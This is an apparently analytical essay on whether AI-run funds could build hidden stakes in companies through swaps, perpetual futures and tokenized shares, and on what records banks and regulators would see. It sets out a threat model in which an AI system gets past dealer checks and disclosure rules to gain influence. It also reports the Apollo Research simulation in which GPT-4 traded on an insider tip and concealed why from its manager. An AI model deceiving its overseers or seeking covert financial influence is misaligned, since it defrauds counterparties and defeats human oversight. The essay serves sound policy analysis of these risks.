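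Singapore's highest court considered trading software in *Quoine v B2C2*. After an error on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold at about 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that this approach works only when a program's output closely matches human intent, which nobody can assume of a complex AI agent. The programmer of the system in the example would have known nothing about the bank's assurance. The dissenting judge would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. That approach suits an AI-run fund better, because the messages with the bank would be enough evidence.

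A court could also look at the people who deployed the system. Someone who lets it negotiate with banks, tells it to keep positions private and never reads its messages may well be reckless. This approach would not cover a system that reached an understanding despite careful supervision, and it would be hard to apply to a memberless LLC whose founder left years ago or to a chain of AI systems from different suppliers.

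Lawmakers could instead drop the mental test and require a filing whenever an investor has an assurance about votes or hedge shares. US regulators already hold companies responsible for misleading environmental claims regardless of intent, although criminal law traditionally does not take this approach to fraud. A conduct test would be the easiest of these to apply to AI, but it would miss a system that could predict its dealers' behavior well enough to need no assurance, as Perry apparently could in Rubicon. A numerical threshold for economic exposure, like those in Britain, the European Union and Australia, would cover that case without a mental test.

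### Acting together without an agreement

Suppose four AI-run entities each own 4.9 percent of a company. Together they own 19.6 percent, which they would have to disclose if they were a group.

Only legal persons count as owners under the law, so there is no need to decide whether copies of one AI model are one agent or several, a question that Arbel and colleagues find very difficult. If one human or company controls all four entities, it is already the beneficial owner of all their shares. The case is harder if four separate owners use the same AI system. In an answer dated November 17, 2026, the SEC staff said that concerted action "including through an intermediary" could lead to a group. A system that told each client to buy because the others were buying might be an intermediary of this kind. But if four copies of a model read the same public data and independently buy the same shares,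 their purchases may look coordinated even though nobody has acted together.

#### Experiments with trading algorithms

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs with private information about a share's value learned to trade by trial and error. A trader with good information profits by trading heavily, but heavy trading moves the price and reduces everyone's gains. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have by competing.

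Dou and colleagues found two reasons the programs limited their trading. When random trading was low and enough investors ignored information about the share's value, the programs traded lightly until the price suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, and then they all did. In other conditions, random price movements sometimes made aggressive orders lose money, and the programs wrongly stopped trying them.

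Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires agreement or intent. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the law on when investors count as a group, because programs that share a learning error are not acting together in any ordinary sense.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, distinguished these cases by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to deviate for one period, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions. If the rival punishes the deviation and makes it unprofitable, the agents are enforcing a cartel. They tested a trading market and a game in which firms set prices.

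| Agents | Market | Result | Rival's response when one agent broke ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learners | Pricing | 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price | Cut its own price by 1.3 times as much |
| Trial-and-error learners | Trading | 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading | None |
| Small language model trained against copies of itself | Trading | Profits 15% above the competitive level | None |
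| Small language model trained against a rival that undercuts | Pricing | About cartel profits | Enforced the high price in 4 of 9 runs |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | Trading | Almost exactly competitive | None detected |

In trading, most of the high profits came from fixed habits. When there was very little random trading, the trial-and-error learners did respond weakly, but departing from the group's behavior was still profitable.

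Messages between agents seem to make collusion more likely. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites simulated auctions in which sellers run by language models colluded more when they could communicate directly. The tendency to collude differed between models and changed with instructions about oversight.

#### What the experiments imply for stake-building

Investors building stakes in the same company also benefit from holding back, because bidding against one another raises the price. The experiments suggest that AI-run entities could learn to do this without exchanging messages. But the programs learned over many repeated rounds, while a campaign for control may happen only once at a given company. The experiments also had no shareholder votes or disclosure thresholds, so they are weak evidence that separate systems could coordinate on replacing a board.

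Tran and Yu's standard also differs from the legal one. Investors can form a group even if none of them would punish a member who left, and programs that punish each other's price cuts have not necessarily coordinated over a company's shares.

Their copying method could still help a court. If changing one entity's purchases had no effect on the others, parallel habits would be the more likely explanation. If the others did respond, they might only be reacting to the share price, so the court would need more evidence. The court would also need access to every system, and the results could be noisy. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of models through OpenAI's servers, the copies agreed in only 23 to 45 percent of calls. Investigators would first have to know which systems to copy, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that tracing responsibility across firms requires knowing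 which agent acted for whom.

If the entities held only standard swaps, proving that they were a group would make no difference, because none of them would have any beneficial ownership to add to the group's total.

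## What an AI-run organization could control without filing, and what records it would leave

In the United States, an AI-run organization that holds only standard cash-settled swaps does not have to file an ownership report, whether it acts alone or alongside others. It still needs money and at least one bank, and both leave records. The swaps give it exposure to a company's shares, meaning that it bears their gains and losses. They sometimes also give it influence, meaning that it can get managers to take its wishes into account. They do not give it control, which is the power to decide who runs the company.

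Suppose such an organization wants exposure to 12 million of the 100 million shares in the company from the opening example, and each share trades at $50. The organization is legally an ordinary fund with one human director, who approves whatever the AI system proposes. The table assumes that the fund invests its own money and has no understanding with its banks about votes or shares.

| Stage | Public | Regulators | Banks | The company |
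|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising capital | Nothing | Usually nothing | Account statements | Nothing |
| Acceptance by a dealer | Nothing | Nothing unless they ask | Names of the fund's main owners and director | Nothing |
| Swaps on 12 million shares | Trades without names, and the banks' own quarterly holdings | Each trade, with the parties | Each bank has its own contracts only | Same as the public |
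| Talks with managers | Nothing unless someone announces them | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the fund says about itself |
| More than 5 percent of the votes | Schedule 13D | Schedule 13D | Its sales of hedge shares | Schedule 13D |

### Capital

With a 20 percent margin, the fund deposits $120 million. It needs more than that to hold the position for the year or two that a campaign to change a company can easily take. If the share price fell by 30 percent, the fund would owe its banks $180 million and would still need a deposit of $84 million on the remaining $420 million of exposure, for a total of about $264 million before interest.

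If the money comes from outside investors, the fund's adviser normally has to register with the SEC once it manages $150 million in private funds, and the registration is public. The investors would also want to know who was making the decisions. A family office such as Archegos does not have to register.

An AI system could in principle earn the money itself, but the known AI-run businesses are tiny. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic thought the model had come close to succeeding but had failed in some curious ways. Its partner in the experiment, the AI safety company Andon Labs, had by then installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to Andon Labs'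 *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and could pay the company's staff to restock the machines.

A later vending business in a newsroom lost more than $1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Andon Labs has since opened stores and cafés where AI agents make the decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at one café advertised for a barista, screened resumes, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers.

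Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark created by Andon Labs, is a longer test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and has to deal with disruptions. A model's headline score is its average over five runs. A bank would care more about the worst run, because a good average can include a run that ended in bankruptcy.

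AI agents' most important weakness here is running out of cash. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that the earlier vending agents did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying. A fund that kept buying swaps this way would lose its position at the first margin call it could not meet. Petersson said that Luna, the agent running one of the stores, understands its finances better. Luna runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this problem may not last.

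In some ways a fund is also easier to run than a shop, because a single large position involves no deliveries or inventory and very few decisions. The shops are therefore decent evidence that an agent can keep an organization going for months with human help, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent could turn a small sum into $264 million.

### Acceptance by a dealer

A bank will not enter into a swap with an anonymous client. When a company opens an account, US anti-money-laundering rules generally require the bank or broker to identify the people who own 25 percent or more of the company and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. SEC rules require a security-based swap dealer to know the essential facts about its client, including the authority of anyone who acts for the client. A company also usually needs more than $10 million in assets to trade such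 swaps privately.

These checks would probably stop an LLC without members or human managers, because it could not truthfully name anyone who manages it. The fund in the example would pass because its director has the legal powers the bank asks about, and the standard questions don't cover how the director reaches decisions.

Dealers also check whether the client can pay, and they have more freedom in how they do this. A bank can ask for financial statements, details of other positions and a contact for margin calls, and it can refuse a client whose answers are vague. But a bank that expects large fees may not question the client very hard. About a dozen banks accepted Archegos despite the insider trading case against Bill Hwang's previous firm.

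An AI system might also give a bank false answers. Luna wrongly told a reporter that its store sold tea. That looks like a simple error, but a similar error about the fund's cash or other swaps would harm a bank that relied on it as much as a lie would.

In a 2023 simulation, the evaluation group Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. The model traded on an insider tip and deliberately concealed this from its manager by giving a different reason for the trade. It did not hide the trade itself, and documented cases of an agent hiding its holdings are hard to find. In the example, the AI would not have to hide anything from the public, because the law does not require disclosure.

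Dealers' checks on clients matter less for a fund that already has accounts with banks. If an established hedge fund gradually let an AI system make its decisions, the names on its accounts would stay the same and nothing would prompt a new check.

### Exposure and access to managers

Once the banks agree, the fund can take on 12 percent of the company's gains and losses without any public report in its name. Britain, the European Union and Australia would require such a report for the same position.

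The exposure has no effect on the company until the fund tells someone about it, because managers can't respond to an investor they have never heard of. To gain influence, the fund has to give up some of its secrecy to the people with the most reason to object. TCI told CSX about its swaps early on, and CSX later mentioned the position in a quarterly report.

The fund has few legal duties at this point, fewer than a large passive shareholder. In answers from September 2026, SEC staff say that a shareholder who files the short Schedule 13G may meet managers at the company's request, ask them to clarify a filing, or discuss its views with someone soliciting votes. If it demands the sale of the company, it has to switch to a Schedule 13D. A fund with only swaps can make the same demand without filing either schedule.

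Managers would probably insist on meeting a person. This is a weak obstacle, because the system can hire people and the fund already has a director. Whoever they met might not know what the system planned to do next. Managers have no easy way to verify a claim about swaps. They can ask for a bank's confirmation, but the fund can refuse, and the managers may then decide to ignore the claim.

Their main reason to listen is that the fund might replace its swaps with voting shares. If they don't think it has the money to do that, 12 percent of the exposure gives it little more influence than a well-argued letter would.

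### Votes

To get voting rights, the fund would have to close the swaps and buy shares. Even with a margin loan, this would take $300 million of the fund's own money. The fund would also have to file a Schedule 13D, which would make its name and its director's name public.

The fund would still be far from control. If the holders of 80 million shares voted in a contest decided by a majority, the winner would need more than 40 million votes. The fund would have 12 million, so it would need just over 28 million more, or about 41 percent of the other votes cast.

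The fund could instead stop at 4.9 percent in shares and keep its swaps, which would avoid a Schedule 13D but still leave other records. US antitrust law normally requires a buyer to notify the authorities and the company before acquiring voting shares worth more than a set amount, about $134 million in 2026, and this purchase would be $245 million. The law exempts people who buy "solely for the purpose of investment" and have no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions, but a fund seeking influence could not honestly claim that exemption. The fund would also hold more than $100 million of listed shares, so it would have to report them on Form 13F, although its first report might not be due until the following February.

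Swaps can give the fund secret exposure, but it would have to disclose its position well before it held enough votes for control. An understanding with a bank about its hedge shares would give the fund both votes and secrecy, but under the SEC staff's answers the fund could then count as the owner of those shares, and at least one person at the bank would have to cooperate.

### Other ways to gain influence

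An AI-run organization may not need secrecy or a large exposure to influence a company if it is good at persuading other shareholders. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil with about 0.02 percent of its shares, because large shareholders agreed with the fund's case.

| Route | Capital in the example | What it gives | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
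| Swaps on 12 percent | $120 million, plus reserves | Exposure, and access if managers choose to listen | None naming the fund |
| 4.9 percent of the shares | $245 million, or half that with a margin loan | Exposure and votes | Form 13F, after a delay |
| A large loan with covenants | The amount lent | A veto over some decisions | The company normally publishes a major loan agreement |
| Being a main supplier or customer | Enough to run the business | Bargaining power | Often the size of the relationship, without the name |
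| Perpetual futures on 12 percent | About $90 million, plus reserves | Exposure | None naming the fund |

A lender can have more power than a shareholder. Covenants are promises by the borrower, such as not to sell a division or take on more debt without the lender's consent. If the company breaks one, the lender may be able to demand its money back, and a company that can't pay will follow much of the lender's advice. But the company chooses its original lenders and knows who they are. Lenders also have this power mainly over weak companies, since strong ones can usually refuse strict covenants or repay the loan.

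The most natural way for an AI-run business to gain influence over a company seems to be becoming a supplier or customer that the company depends on, because the business already buys and sells. A company that gets 20 percent of its revenue from one customer will try hard to keep it. US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue, but not to name the customer. The company knows who the customer is, at least on paper. The influence is also limited, because a customer can get a better price or a change to a product but will have trouble choosing the chief executive.

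Of these routes, swaps offer the most exposure for the least public disclosure, but less power over decisions than the loan or the direct stake.

### Perpetual futures and tokenized shares

To avoid banks, an AI system might use markets that grew out of cryptocurrency trading. Their main product is the perpetual future, a futures contract that never expires. Traders on one side regularly pay those on the other, which keeps the contract's price close to the price of the share it tracks.

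The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) let perpetual futures on individual US stocks onto regulated exchanges in November 2026. In May, a CFTC (2026) policy statement had called for case-by-case review of perpetual contracts on assets other than bitcoin. Three exchanges applied in September, and the contracts counted as approved when the agency did not object by November 2, according to the investor newsletter *The CFTC Let Perpetual Futures Onto U.S. Stocks* (Gayed, 2026). The exchange Kalshi soon offered them on more than 50 companies.

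The legal status of stock perpetuals is unsettled. A group whose members include the exchange operator Cboe and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, arguing that the contracts are security-based swaps, which only the SEC may regulate. Judge Valerie Caproni thought the group was likely to win but refused to halt trading, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority*. The SEC has sided with the CFTC, according to Law360's *SEC, Platforms Back CFTC In Stock Perpetuals Challenge*. The outcome will affect who may trade the contracts and where, but probably not ownership disclosure, because economic exposure alone does not make an investor an owner under either classification.

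*The CFTC Cleared Perpetual Futures on Individual U.S. Stocks* (2026) says the contracts compete with swaps for hedge funds' business. The futures require a smaller deposit than the swaps in the example. At the margin of about 15 percent in the US filings, $600 million of exposure would require a $90 million deposit. Coinbase's Bermuda company offers customers outside the United States exposure of up to 25 times their deposit on some stock contracts, which would reduce the deposit to $24 million if the market were deep enough.

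However, a position that large could be very expensive to keep. When heavy buying pushes the contract's price above the share's, buyers pay sellers. Coinbase's US exchange filed a contract design that caps this payment at 0.10 percent an hour. On $600 million that is $600,000 an hour, so 13 hours at the cap would cost more than a quarter's interest on the swaps. The cap is a worst case, because other traders would sell the contract and narrow the price gap.

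Votes would also be harder to get through perpetual futures than through swaps. A clearinghouse stands between buyers and sellers, and the sellers are many unconnected traders. Some sellers will buy shares as a hedge, but the fund would not know which ones, so it could not ask them for the shares as LVMH asked its banks.

#### Size in 2026

The crypto exchange Hyperliquid lets anyone who puts up 500,000 of its tokens open a new market, including markets that track stocks. Trading in these markets rose from $85.5 billion in June 2026 to $114.75 billion in July, according to Armani's *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets* (2026). Trading volume counts the same money many times as traders go in and out, so open interest, the value of contracts still open, is a better measure for a lasting stake. On May 19, open interest in single-stock contracts was $696 million,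 according to Allium's *Non-crypto perps were 28% of Hyperliquid open interest in May* (2026). The fund's $600 million in one company would have equaled 86 percent of that.

Tokenized shares are digital tokens on a blockchain that represent shares or track their price. EconoTimes' *Tokenized Stock Products Reach $4.67 Billion but Remain a Sliver* (2026) reports that tokenized stocks and exchange-traded funds totaled about 0.0038 percent of the markets they track on November 3. The number of products worth more than $1 million had grown from three in January 2025 to 348.

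Some of these tokens are real shares in a new format. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) let Nasdaq trade shares in tokenized form from March, with the same rights as ordinary shares, according to Ledger Insights' *SEC approves Nasdaq tokenized trading*. In September, the SEC exempted certain blockchain trading venues from registering as exchanges for five years. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) lists conditions including limits on trading in each stock, a ban on lending to buyers, and records that the SEC can inspect. Only approved participants may trade. Since these tokens carry votes, a holder of more than 5 percent would have to file like any other shareholder.

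Other tokens carry no votes. One group, xStocks, was worth $1.03 billion in October and is not marketed to Americans, according to EconoTimes' *On-Chain Assets Managed Through xStocks Reach $1.03 Billion* (2026). WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) notes that the September exemption excludes synthetic tokens. Katten's *SEC Issues Guidance on Tokenized Securities* reports the SEC staff's view that a token giving only economic exposure to one company may itself be a security-based swap. If it is, a seller could offer it to ordinary investors only by registering it and trading it on a national exchange.

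Anyone can see the position held at a Hyperliquid wallet address but not who owns the address, whereas a swap is hidden from the public but the bank knows its client. An AI system would therefore have less trouble gaining access to Hyperliquid, but other traders could watch a very large position grow and trade against it. For now these markets are too small for the example company, and exposure there gives the holder no way to obtain votes.

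### What outsiders could notice

The shares the banks buy as hedges are the most visible trace of the swaps. If a million of the company's shares trade each day and the three banks together buy a fifth of them, they need 60 trading days, or about 12 weeks, to buy 12 million. If they start in early January, they finish around the end of the first quarter. The shares then appear on the banks' Forms 13F, which are due in mid-May, more than four months after the buying began. A bank files a Schedule 13G only if its own total passes 5 percent.

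An analyst could compare two quarters and see that three dealers had each added about 4 million shares. One bank's employee suspected Archegos's position in GSX for much this reason. But there are many innocent explanations:

- The banks may be hedging swaps for dozens of unrelated clients, or options and convertible bonds.
- They may hold the shares for wealthy customers whose accounts they manage.
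- An index may have added the company, so that dealers need its shares to make a market in index funds.
- A merger announcement may have attracted funds that bet on deals going through.

False alarms would be common. Suppose such clusters appeared at 200 companies in a quarter and a single hidden investor was behind four of them. Someone who suspected all 200 would be wrong 98 percent of the time. Other signs, such as steady buying without news or an unfamiliar fund asking for a meeting, would help narrow the list, but none would reveal that an AI system was making the fund's decisions.

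The SEC could detect the fund's 12 percent position much more easily than the public could, because it has full records of swap trades and could add up the contracts. Detection would be harder if the position were spread over several legal entities with no obvious link, and the end of FinCEN's ownership register for US companies has made such links harder to find. Even if the SEC found a large position, the trade records would not show who controlled it, or whether the controller was a person or an AI.

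### How remote the danger is

The reasons not to worry are mostly the money and people the fund would need. It would need hundreds of millions of dollars, while the AI-run businesses described in public have dealt in thousands. It would also need a director, at least one lawyer, and banks willing to use their balance sheets to support its swaps. Any of them could ask questions or walk away. A fall in the share price could wipe out the fund's deposit, and a single bank could refuse new swaps or raise its margin requirement. If everything went well, the fund would have a large bet on a company, and perhaps the company's managers would listen to it.

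Much of this holds only for an organization that starts from nothing. An existing fund that hands its decisions to an AI system already has capital, a director and banks. Exposure to a smaller company also costs less. For a company worth $200 million, 12 percent exposure is $24 million, and a 20 percent deposit is $4.8 million. Dealers may be reluctant to hedge a swap on such thinly traded shares, as Judge Winter expected, though in Rubicon they were willing to when Perry sold them its own shares.

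The human checks are also weaker than they look, because most of them test whether a responsible person exists and whether the client can pay. A director who approves everything the system proposes passes the first test, and a profitable system passes the second. Nobody in the chain has a duty to find out who is really deciding, so each person could do their job properly without asking.

On this evidence, secret control of a large company through standard swaps is very unlikely, with or without AI, because acquiring the votes would require a filing. Secret exposure is much easier to get. An AI-run fund with enough capital could build it now, and the SEC would hold the trade records but might not have added them up. It is harder to judge what would happen if many such funds held exposure across many companies and managers got used to hearing from them. No single position would then look alarming,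 and US ownership filings would not show the total.
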